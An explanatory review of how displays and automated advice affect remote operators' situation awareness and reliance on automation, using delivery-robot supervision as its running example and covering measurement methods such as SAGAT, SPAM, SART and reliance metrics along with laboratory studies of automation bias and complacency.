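# How displays and AI-generated information affect human operators' situation awareness and reliance on automation

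## What does a remote supervisor do, and what are situation awareness and reliance?

A remote supervisor oversees automated systems from a distance and steps in when they cannot handle a situation. These systems include drones, robotaxis, ships, power plants and, more recently, software agents. Supervisors get nearly all their information about the system from a screen, so what it shows affects how well they understand the situation and how readily they go along with the automation instead of checking it.

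An operator of delivery robots, for example, supervises several at once from a control centre. The operator has a map of the robots' locations, a front camera feed from each one, and a list of alerts. For most of a trip, a robot navigates the pavement on its own. When it stops at a crossing, a request for a "go" or "no-go" appears in the list, and the operator opens the camera feed, looks at the traffic and presses a button.

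### The job at the desk

Grimberg, Boker and Lanir reported in *Interviewing stakeholders on the teleoperation of last-mile delivery robots* (2024) that requests for help reach operators much as calls reach call-centre staff. They interviewed fifteen people from the industry, mostly founders, managers and designers, and drew their first findings from seven of the interviews. None of the fifteen had the job title of remote operator, so this account of the work is indirect.

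Some requests are for a go/no-go decision at a crossing or another marked spot. Others come from robots that are stuck because a wheel has caught or because a fallen tree or a crowd blocks the only path they may follow. Sometimes the GPS or wireless signal is weak or lost. The operator may drive the robot manually, pick a command for it, work through a script, or send out a technician, which is expensive. Operators also help customers, for instance when a lid will not open. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), a later interview study, describes a similar range of tasks, from monitoring to active intervention.

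Screens differ a good deal between companies. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) reports that many interfaces show the camera feeds of several robots side by side. Operators watch the feeds continuously in some control rooms and manage by exception in others, which means leaving the robots alone until an alert arrives.

Companies want each operator to look after more robots. During the pandemic, Postmates began with one supervisor per robot in a new neighbourhood and raised the number of robots over some weeks, according to Transport Topics' *Delivery Robot Operators Adjust to Home Environment*. In November 2022, SupplyChainBrain reported that Serve Robotics had one supervisor for every four robots and hoped to reach one for hundreds. An operator who divides attention evenly among four robots can give each one fifteen seconds of every minute. With a hundred robots, the share falls to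 0.6 seconds, and Grimberg and colleagues report that it takes a few seconds to look at a feed and grasp what is happening. Somewhere between four robots and a hundred, the operator can no longer watch them all and has to depend on alerts to learn that anything is wrong.

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A computer runs the machine by itself for short stretches and under limited conditions, while a person sets its goals, monitors it, and takes over or reprograms it when necessary. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the idea for undersea vehicles, where the water is often murky and the link to the surface may be slow and noisy. The person and computer can share control by working on the same task at the same time, or trade control by handing the task back and forth. The robot at the crossing is an example of trading,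 because the software drives to the kerb, leaves the decision to a person, and then drives on.

Remote operators also get less sensory information than they would beside the robot. Somebody walking next to it would hear a lorry reversing, feel the pavement tilt and notice a bicycle in their peripheral vision. The operator sees only what the cameras cover, on a flat screen and with a slight delay. Some delivery robots carry microphones, which can restore part of the sound. But an operator at a desk can't feel the robot move, and has to infer from a tilting picture that a wheel has dropped.

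Remote helpers for driverless cars face much the same difficulties. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026), the law professor Matthew Wansley writes that the connection can lag or drop, requests can surge, and helpers can tire or misunderstand the vehicle's situation.

### Three levels of situation awareness

Researchers usually describe that last failure as a loss of situation awareness. Most of them start from the three-level model that Endsley (1995) set out in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises the levels as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will probably happen to them next.

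Suppose one of the robots has stopped halfway over a crossing. Perception means the operator sees that its speed is zero and that the side of a van fills the camera view. Comprehension means realising that the van is unloading, so the robot is stuck in the road and will not move by itself. Projection means predicting that the lights will change in a few seconds and that cars will then turn into the lane where the robot stands.

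An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Someone who notices the van and the zero but takes the stop for an ordinary pause in traffic has perceived everything but does not know that the robot needs help. A larger video window might help the operator see the van without helping with projection. A countdown to the next change of lights would probably help more with projection.

Endsley identifies attention and working memory, which holds the few things a person can keep in mind at once, as critical limits on situation awareness. Supervising delivery robots strains both, because the street and the problem change each time the operator switches robots, and the operator has to work out the new situation from scratch.

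Good situation awareness does not guarantee a good decision. An operator may understand the crossing perfectly and still press the wrong button, or choose correctly by luck without understanding it. Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a scientific concept, but the three levels are still a convenient way to describe what an operator missed.

### Four stages of automation

The operator needs to understand different things depending on which parts of the job the software does. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers sort automation into four stages, which roughly follow how a person handles a task.

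- Acquiring information: cameras and other sensors scan the street, and software may choose which feed to enlarge.
- Analysing it: software labels a shape as a pedestrian, or estimates when the robot will arrive.
- Deciding: software selects "wait" or "go", or recommends one of them.
- Acting: software turns the wheels.

Each stage can be automated a little or a lot, independently of the others. The robot that stops at the kerb drives itself, and its software does much of the sensing and analysis, but a person decides whether to cross. If the company changed one setting so that the robot crossed unless the operator objected within five seconds, the software would do most of the deciding, though the screen might look almost the same. Researchers call the total amount of automation across all the stages the degree of automation. A decision aid is software that alerts, recommends or diagnoses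 but leaves the decision to a person.

The stage also affects whether the operator can catch a mistake. When software wrongly recommends "go" beside a clear picture of a cyclist, the operator can see the evidence against the advice. But if the software has shrunk that feed to a thumbnail because it rated the scene as dull, the operator may never know there was something to check.

### Trust and reliance

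A remote supervisor cannot inspect how the software arrived at each label and recommendation. Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust guides people when automation is too complex to understand fully. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, either human or software, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

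Reliance is behaviour: acting on the automation's output, or assuming that all is well when it gives no alert. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator who distrusts the crossing advice may follow it anyway because nine other requests are waiting. Another may trust the automatic route planner but steer by hand because setting up the planner takes longer than driving round the obstacle. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer operators' trust from a log of button presses, or predict what operators will press from a questionnaire about trust.

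Trust helps only to the extent that it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call this match "calibration". Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

An operator's trust can match the automation's average reliability and still be wrong in particular conditions. Suppose the crossing advice is correct 99 times in 100 in dry weather and 80 times in 100 in snow, and that a tenth of all crossings happen in snow. Over the year the advice is correct about 97% of the time, but an operator who assumes 97% in all weathers trusts it far too much in snow. In Lee and See's terms, this operator's trust lacks resolution, because it changes little or not at all when the automation's capability changes a lot. Lee and See also consider how specific trust is, meaning whether it applies to one function, such as obstacle detection,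 or to the robot as a whole. In the demanding sense, calibrated trust matches the automation's reliability in the case at hand. An operator handling a single request needs this kind of trust, because a yearly average does not settle whether this robot should cross this road now.

To reach it, people need information about the automation, which Lee and See sort into performance (how well the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A display could show some of each, for example a record of recent errors in snow, the reason for a recommendation, and a note that the obstacle detector was not designed for use at night.

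### Misuse, disuse and the errors that follow

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse of automation, which are now the standard terms for bad reliance. Misuse is over-reliance, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who do the rest of the job.

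False alarms often cause disuse, and even accurate software can raise more false alarms than true ones when the event it detects is rare. Suppose software that checks whether a robot has tipped over catches 99% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If a robot has really tipped over in one check out of every thousand, then 100,000 checks include 100 real cases and 99,900 harmless ones. The software raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms are false. An operator who begins to ignore them is right that most are false, but will eventually ignore a real one. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to alarm thresholds, which are often set without accounting for how rare the event is.

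Over-reliance is relying on automation when checking or disagreeing would have given a better result. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to use automated cues instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The narrower meaning is more useful here because people also over-rely for other reasons, such as having no time to check.

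*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, defines two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. Experimenters have observed both in students and professional pilots since the 1990s. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, a robot halts in a cycle lane, the software classes the stop as routine and shows no alert, and the operator never opens the video feed, which clearly shows the lane markings. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, the software recommends "go" and the operator presses "go" even though a cyclist is in the picture.

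A complacent operator checks the automation less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Avoiding complacency doesn't require constant watching. When one operator supervises a dozen robots, even the best possible checking schedule leaves gaps, and an operator who misses a failure in one of those gaps has made an omission error without being complacent. This makes it hard to assign blame from a single accident. Complacency and automation bias do overlap, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on both, treats attention as central to each.

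### From the street to the button

Something can mislead the operator at each of the seven links between the traffic at the crossing and the press of the button: world, sensors, model, display, attention, judgement and action. "Model" here means the software's representation of the street, including its map, object labels and predictions.

| Link | One way it can mislead the operator |
|---|---|
| World | A police officer waves cars through a red light, so a red light for cars no longer means that the road is safe to cross. |
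| Sensors | Slush on the lens hides the side of the road from which a cyclist is coming. |
| Model | The map is older than the roadworks, and the planned path on the screen runs straight into a trench. |
| Display | The video stops, and the operator takes an unchanging picture for an unchanging street. |
| Attention | Sudden movement in another robot's feed draws the operator's eyes away from the crossing. |
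| Judgement | The operator sees the cyclist but gives more weight to the label "clear to cross". |
| Action | The operator presses "go" in time, but the command reaches the robot after the lights have changed. |

The example of the stopped video comes from interviews by Grimberg and colleagues, who list it among the threats to situation awareness. An operator who reasons correctly from the old picture still reaches the wrong answer. A display that greyed out old video, or showed its age in seconds, would address this problem more directly than a reminder to be careful.

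Attention is harder to fix this way. Zhou and colleagues list four factors that predict where an operator will look: how conspicuous a part of the screen is, how likely the operator thinks it is that something will happen there, how useful it is to look there, and how much effort looking takes. A designer can make the crossing feed bright and put it in the middle of the screen. But if the last five hundred crossings went smoothly, the operator expects nothing to happen there, and a brighter border changes that expectation very little.

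## How are situation awareness and over-reliance measured?

To find out whether a brighter border or a countdown to the next change of lights helps an operator, researchers have to measure both what the operator knows about the situation and what the operator does with the automation's advice.

Neither situation awareness nor over-reliance has a standard measurement instrument. Buyers commonly require that a new system maintain or improve situation awareness, but according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), testers have no agreed way to quantify it. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) counted 38 tools across 14 systematic reviews. The best known are SAGAT, SPAM and SART.

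### SAGAT: freeze the task and ask

Mica Endsley, who proposed the three-level model, designed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) for simulators. With simulated delivery robots it would go like this:

1. The researchers work out, goal by goal, what an operator needs to know, and write questions with checkable answers. "Which robots are stationary?" tests perception, "Why has robot 4 stopped?" tests comprehension, and "Which robot will need help within the next minute?" tests projection.
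2. The operator starts work. At a moment the operator cannot predict, the researchers freeze the simulation and blank the screens.
3. The operator answers a batch of questions from memory, and the simulation resumes.
4. The researchers compare the answers with what was true in the simulator at the freeze, and score each level separately.

Moens and colleagues list the published rules for freezing a scenario to question operators. Each scenario should have at least two or three freezes at random moments, the first no earlier than three minutes in and the others three to six minutes apart. Each freeze should last at most two minutes and cover about ten to fifteen questions. Researchers often depart from these rules, for instance by asking all the questions at the end.

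Because the screens are blank, SAGAT tests only what the operator holds in mind. An operator who never memorises battery levels because they are always on screen will get those questions wrong, even though a glance would have answered them. The questions may also alter the situation awareness they are meant to measure. Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected that prompts act as cues, and an operator who has just answered three questions about batteries will probably monitor them more closely afterwards.

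Results are also hard to compare across studies, since each task needs its own questions. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* found five studies that tested SAGAT but could not pool them for this reason. Traffic on a real street also cannot be paused to ask questions, a problem that *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* raises for remote driving.

### SPAM: ask while the task runs

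The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed, leaves the task running and the screens on. Researchers first send a message asking whether the operator is ready for a question. Once the operator accepts, the question appears, and they may look at the display before answering. The researchers record whether the answer is right and how long it took. A fast answer suggests that the operator either already knew it or knew exactly where to look, and knowing where to look may be just as good for someone working from a screen. A long wait before accepting suggests a heavy workload.

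Letting operators choose when to answer questions biases the measurement toward quiet periods, so researchers learn least about busy ones. Operators can also trade speed against accuracy, which makes a slow, correct answer hard to compare with a fast, wrong one. And a question about a particular robot may prompt the operator to check it and notice a problem they would otherwise have missed.

### SART: let operators rate themselves

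With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), the operator finishes the task and then fills in rating scales. They cover the demands the situation made on attention, the supply of attention the operator had available, and how well the operator understood what was going on. The usual formula is:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

On scales from 1 to 7, an operator who rates understanding 6, demand 3 and supply 5 gets a score of 8. If the next shift is busier and demand rises to 6, the score drops to 5, even though the operator reports understanding the situation just as well. Because the formula includes workload, SART scores should correlate with it, and several studies in the reviews by Moens and colleagues found that they did. Ratings also tend to rise after a success and fall after a failure, regardless of what the operator knew at the time.

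SART's larger weakness is that people cannot rate their ignorance of something they never noticed, so the operator who missed the van has no reason to give a low rating. Most studies that used both SART and probe questions found no significant correlation between the two. The ratings can still be useful as a measure of confidence, because an operator who feels well informed but answers the probes wrongly is unlikely to look for the missing information.

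### How well do the measures work?

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, pooled 243 studies of SAGAT, SPAM and their variants. SAGAT detected a difference that theory predicted, such as between two displays or between novices and experts, in 94% of studies. Real-time probes did so in 73% and SPAM in 64%. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. SPAM interfered with the operator's work in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, while none of the 11 that checked SAGAT found that it worsened performance or workload.

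The 94% figure comes from the 64 studies that followed SAGAT's prescribed procedure; across all 152 studies, it was 85.5%. Such tallies also make every measure look better than it is if studies that found no difference tend to stay unpublished. Moens and colleagues point out that they drew the favourable evidence on SAGAT's validity from two reviews by its inventor, though those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different teams. They still recommend SAGAT as current best practice, which seems reasonable for simulators, where the alternatives have either weaker evidence or a less direct link to what the operator knows.

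Higher situation awareness scores tend to go with better task performance, but estimates of the strength of this association differ. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in the journal *Ergonomics*, combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association. Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors had earlier coded 678 effects from 77 papers and reached a much less favorable conclusion. Their average correlation was 0.26, so differences in measured awareness account for about 7% of differences in performance. Individual effects plausibly ranged from −0.15 to 0.60.

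The disagreement is more about interpretation than numbers, since many psychologists would call 0.26 nearly moderate. But Bakdash's team concluded that raising situation awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. Better SAGAT scores with a new map are therefore not yet evidence that operators will make fewer mistakes with it.

### Reading awareness from the eyes and the body

Eye tracking could suit a control room because it doesn't require asking the operator questions. Eye trackers record where the operator looks and for how long, so they can show that the operator never looked at the camera feed of the crossing, but not whether an operator who did look understood that the van was unloading. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reviewed studies that compared physiological signals with direct measures of situation awareness. Of the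 ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation with at least one eye-tracking measure. This is weak evidence, because a study that tests many eye-tracking measures is fairly likely to find one that correlates by chance.

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) combined six sensors to record 31 people's brain activity, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweat. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) The participants, most of whom had never flown an aircraft, spent 24 minutes on a NASA task battery in which they watched dials, took over from a failing autopilot, answered radio calls and pumped fuel between tanks. The simulation froze twelve times, and each time the screens went blank while participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each of the three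 levels of situation awareness.

The researchers then tested how well the signals predicted scores that the statistical model had not yet seen. On their measure, 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. The result was 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. Even the comprehension result was better than that of models trained on shuffled scores, so the signals contain some information. Some of the shortfall is probably due to chance in the scores themselves, since a person who guesses at six yes-or-no questions gets three right on average and sometimes five. Still, these readings would give software that adjusts a display almost no information about whether the operator understood the situation.

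### Are these things real? The "folk model" dispute

Some researchers think the problem is in the concepts being measured. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that the field had adopted everyday notions and treated them as scientific explanations, with complacency as their main example. They said that these folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

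Dekker made the same complaint about situation awareness in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), recalling John Flach's earlier warning about circular reasoning. In the delivery robot example, the reasoning would be circular if we said the operator left the robot in the road because they had lost situation awareness, and our only evidence for that loss was that they left the robot in the road. In an accident inquiry, this reasoning can be mistaken for a finding, and it puts the blame on the operator.

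In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against criticism. They cited a large body of experiments on each, and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. SAGAT supports the last point, because the experimenter scores the operator's answers against the state of the simulator, regardless of what the operator then decided.

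The correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance is evidence against both the view that situation awareness is only another name for good performance and the view that it is the main thing performance depends on. If either were true, the correlation should be much higher, although noisy measurement would weaken it in both cases. The charge of circularity seems much more damaging to explanations given after an accident, when nobody measured awareness beforehand, than to experiments with probe questions.

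A third position keeps the concept but applies it to the whole system. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, treats situation awareness as something that people, tools and displays have together, and that the system loses as a whole. An inquiry into the stranded robot would then ask why the software classed the stop as routine and where else the information about the van had gone. Those are better questions for an inquiry, but they leave researchers with less to measure, and Moens and colleagues found few tools for assessing the awareness of a whole system.

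### Counting what operators do with advice

Over-reliance seems easier to measure than situation awareness, because reliance is behaviour that software can log. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these logs. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

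The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, examined four sets of medical decisions, more than 15,000 in total, by 330 clinicians. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between the sets. The agreement rate does not distinguish a doctor who would have made the same diagnosis alone from one who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice.

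Asking for a decision before the advice appears separates those two doctors. Researchers can then compute a switching rate:

switching rate = changes from one's own answer to the advised answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

An experiment at West Point, the US military academy, measured reliance by whether people switched to the advice they were given. The equivalent for numerical estimates is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. An operator who expects a robot in 10 minutes, sees a forecast of 20 and settles on 14 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. But following wrong advice raises both measures as much as following right advice does.

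Studies of alarms need to measure what operators do when an alarm sounds separately from what they do when it stays silent, because an operator can be cautious in one case and careless in the other. Someone who opens the camera feed after every alert but never otherwise will look diligent in a log of responses to alerts, but will miss every problem the software doesn't flag. Joachim Meyer called acting when an alarm sounds "compliance" and carrying on when it stays silent "reliance", though research on AI advice usually calls both reliance.

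To detect over-reliance, researchers count how often the operator looks at the raw information, such as the camera feed behind a "clear to cross" label. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a test for complacency has to compare these checks with those of an ideal observer. This comparison makes complacency measurable in a way that Dekker and Hollnagel found lacking, but researchers must first work out when an ideal observer would check.

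### Telling right advice from wrong

Over-reliance, strictly defined, can be observed only when the automation is wrong, so researchers have to analyze correct and incorrect advice separately. For example, an aid might give 100 go/no-go recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. An operator works through them with display A and through a comparable set with display B.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Display A | Display B |
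|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | count, out of 75 | 60 | 69 |
| Wrong advice accepted | count, out of 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | all advice accepted | 70 | 79 |
| Correct decisions | right advice accepted + wrong advice refused | 75 | 84 |
| Hit rate (H) | right advice accepted ÷ all right advice | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| False acceptance rate (F) | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 0.40 | 0.40 |
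| Correct rejection rate | 1 − F | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | z(H) − z(F) | about 1.10 | about 1.66 |
| Response bias (c) | −½ [z(H) + z(F)] | about −0.29 | about −0.58 |

Agreement rises by nine points with display B because the operator accepts nine correct recommendations that they previously rejected. The operator accepts ten wrong recommendations with either display, so the rise does not indicate more over-reliance, though a manager could read it that way. If the operator had accepted 60 correct and 19 wrong recommendations, agreement would also have been 79, but only 66 decisions would have been correct.

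Agreement can change even when the operator's behavior stays the same, because it also depends on how often the aid is right. It equals p × H + (1 − p) × F, where p is the share of advice that is right, and H and F are the shares of right and wrong advice that the operator accepts. If an operator accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, an update that improves the aid from 75% to 95% right raises agreement from 70% to 78%.

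The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84, z(0.92) about 1.41 and z(0.40) about −0.25. A d′ of 0 means the operator accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means the operator leans towards agreeing. An experiment on managing drones reported its results in these terms.

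With display B, d′ is higher, meaning the operator is better at telling right advice from wrong, but c is further below zero, meaning the operator is also more willing to accept advice. These changes offset each other for wrong advice, so the operator accepts ten wrong recommendations with either display. With display B's d′ and display A's c, the operator would have accepted about seven. The number of wrong recommendations accepted is therefore worth reporting alongside d′ and c, since neither measure alone determines it.

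*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that found something close to display B. Adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All these measures require a fair number of wrong recommendations. If operators accept 10 of 25 wrong recommendations, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. An aid that is wrong once in a hundred cases has to make about 2,500 recommendations to produce 25 wrong ones, and someone then has to identify them.

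### What would the operator have decided alone?

The table still mixes two kinds of error. Some of the ten wrong acceptances may be mistakes the operator would have made without any aid. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, think this matters ethically as well as statistically, because there is a difference between misleading someone and failing to rescue them. They ask for a decision before and after the advice, set aside the cases in which the two already agreed, and calculate two scores:

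relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong

Suppose that our operator, judging alone, gets 55 of the 75 cases with right advice correct and 18 of the 25 with wrong advice, and never changes an answer that matches the aid's. The operator and the aid then disagree in 38 cases. The aid is right in 20 of these, and the operator switches to its answer in 5 of the 20 with display A and in 14 with display B, so RAIR rises from 25% to 70%. The operator is right in the other 18 and switches to the wrong answer in three of them with either display, so RSR is 83% with both. The other seven of the ten wrong recommendations that the operator accepts match mistakes the operator had already made.

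Schemmer and colleagues tried the scores on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it. Highlighting the words raised RAIR from 29.59% to 38.87%, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). RSR changed little, from 71.87% to 69.45%. The researchers chose the sixteen reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to study, but few people would keep using an aid that was wrong so often.

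Studies measure appropriate reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the traditional distinction between accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, ten used the scores by Schemmer and colleagues or similar ones, and two took a "technology dominance" view, which uses odds ratios. Their terms also conflict. When a person who is initially wrong accepts correct advice, the traditional view calls this appropriate reliance, but the dominance view calls it "beneficial over-reliance" (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024). Readers therefore need to check whether "over-reliance" in an abstract refers to a mistake.

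Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and in twenty, participants made an initial decision before seeing the advice. Having to commit to an answer first might make people think harder than they would in a control room, where the recommendation usually arrives together with the request for a decision.

### How good could the decisions have been?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to calling every acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance. If an aid is right 95% of the time in cases that look like this one, accepting its advice is sensible even on the occasion when it turns out to be wrong. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the advice when it differs from the person's own judgement:

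γ = Pr(final decision = advice | advice ≠ own judgement)

A person over-relies if γ is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. Guo and colleagues also compare actual results with two reference points. The baseline is the result the rational decision-maker would get by always following the aid or always following the person, whichever is better on average. The benchmark is the result they would get by choosing between the two case by case.

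In our example the operator alone would get 73 decisions right and the aid 75, so the baseline is 75. With display A the operator also gets 75, and all that checking has gained nothing over pressing "accept" every time. As a rough ceiling we can use a chooser with perfect insight, who gets 93 right, because in seven cases both the operator and the aid are wrong. (The true benchmark would be lower, since the evidence in front of the operator never settles every case.)

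The perfect chooser adopts the advice in 20 of the 38 disagreements (53%). The operator adopts it in 8 with display A (21%) and in 17 with display B (45%). Compared with the perfect chooser's 53%, an operator who accepts ten wrong recommendations still counts as under-relying on the aid.

Guo and colleagues also split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from adopting advice too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from adopting it in the wrong cases. With display A, an operator who adopted the advice only 8 times, but always in the best cases, would get 81 decisions right. The actual operator loses 12 correct decisions by adopting the advice too seldom (93 − 81) and 6 by adopting it in the wrong cases (81 − 75). With display B, the reliance loss is 3 and the discrimination loss is 6. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the baseline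 and the benchmark, here 18, to compare experiments.

By this measure, display B made the operator follow the aid more often but did not reduce the loss from poor discrimination, even though d′ rose. Both results are correct. d′ rose because the operator accepted nine more pieces of right advice and no more wrong ones. The discrimination loss depends on the three times the aid misled the operator, and the loss from those was the same as before.

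This distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who gave people AI help with multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test. They suspected that the AI's explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on it. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning participants to trust the AI less would therefore hardly have helped, but showing them which kinds of question it tended to get wrong might have.

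Researchers using this method need the person's own judgement from before the advice and the correct answer from afterwards, but the logs of working control rooms usually contain neither. If every case is unique, as pictures of a street are, researchers can only estimate upper and lower bounds for the benchmark.

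## Why do operators miss what their automation misses?

An operator can fail to notice a robot stopped in a cycle lane because the software usually raises an alert when something is wrong, so the operator no longer looks for trouble unless alerted. The operator can also miss it because people who watch screens for a long time overlook things, with or without automation. To tell these two causes apart, researchers need a second group that watches the same events without an automated aid. They also need to know the right response to every event, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory simulations, usually with students as operators.

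### The same events with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made this comparison with 80 undergraduates, who each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. According to Skitka's description in the NASA report, the screen had four parts. The students' most constant task was keeping an aircraft symbol on a moving target with a joystick. In another corner, a map showed the aircraft passing red and blue triangles, and students pressed a matching button at each one. A third corner held gauges that sometimes drifted into a red zone, and students had ten seconds to press a button before the gauge returned to normal. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses in the fourth corner.

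Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and recommended the wrong response to another six, so it handled 88 correctly. The experimenters told the students beforehand that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the map and gauges were always right. The evidence needed to catch a mistake was on the same 14-inch screen, so students did not have to open another window.

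Students missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the six unannounced events without the aid and 2.44 (41%) of the same events with it, so ordinary lapses of attention explain very little of the difference. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses works out at 59%.) Aided students also followed the wrong recommendation on average 3.92 times out of six. Only one never did so, and nearly a quarter did so all six times.

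Yet the aided group scored better overall.

| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In Skitka's study, students with the aid handled about eleven more events correctly than unaided students when the aid was right, and about six fewer when it was wrong. (Skitka does not report the unaided group's score on the events where the aid was wrong, but it can be inferred from the totals.) At these rates, the aided students would have done worse overall only if the aid had failed on more than roughly 20% of events, instead of 12%. This estimate assumes that students would not have checked the aid more if it had failed more often, but they probably would have.

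A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The students averaged 88.67, because they responded correctly to between five and six of the aid's twelve failures but got about five of the other events wrong. They did barely better than the software alone would have, even though they had perfect gauges to check it against.

### Failures that keep the same rhythm

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, varied how reliable the automation was and whether its reliability changed. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while software monitored for system malfunctions and dealt with those it detected. They also had to catch any malfunctions the software missed.

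The software always caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some participants and 9 of every 16 for others. For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Participants whose software switched caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those whose software stayed at one rate. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly every malfunction the software missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

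The 33% is hard to explain if complacency is only a response to a good record, because the constant group included people whose software missed almost half of all malfunctions. Regularity also seems to matter. Operators get repeated reminders to check the software when its performance drops every other ten minutes, but none when its performance stays the same.

Real monitoring software fails far less often than this. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. Participants who also had to do tracking and fuel-management tasks were less likely to detect the failure than participants who only monitored, and they were less likely to detect it when it came late in the session than when it came early. So the effect does not depend on repeated failures. But a single failure yields only one detection or miss per person, so it is a coarse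 measure of how closely each person was watching.

### Where the attention goes

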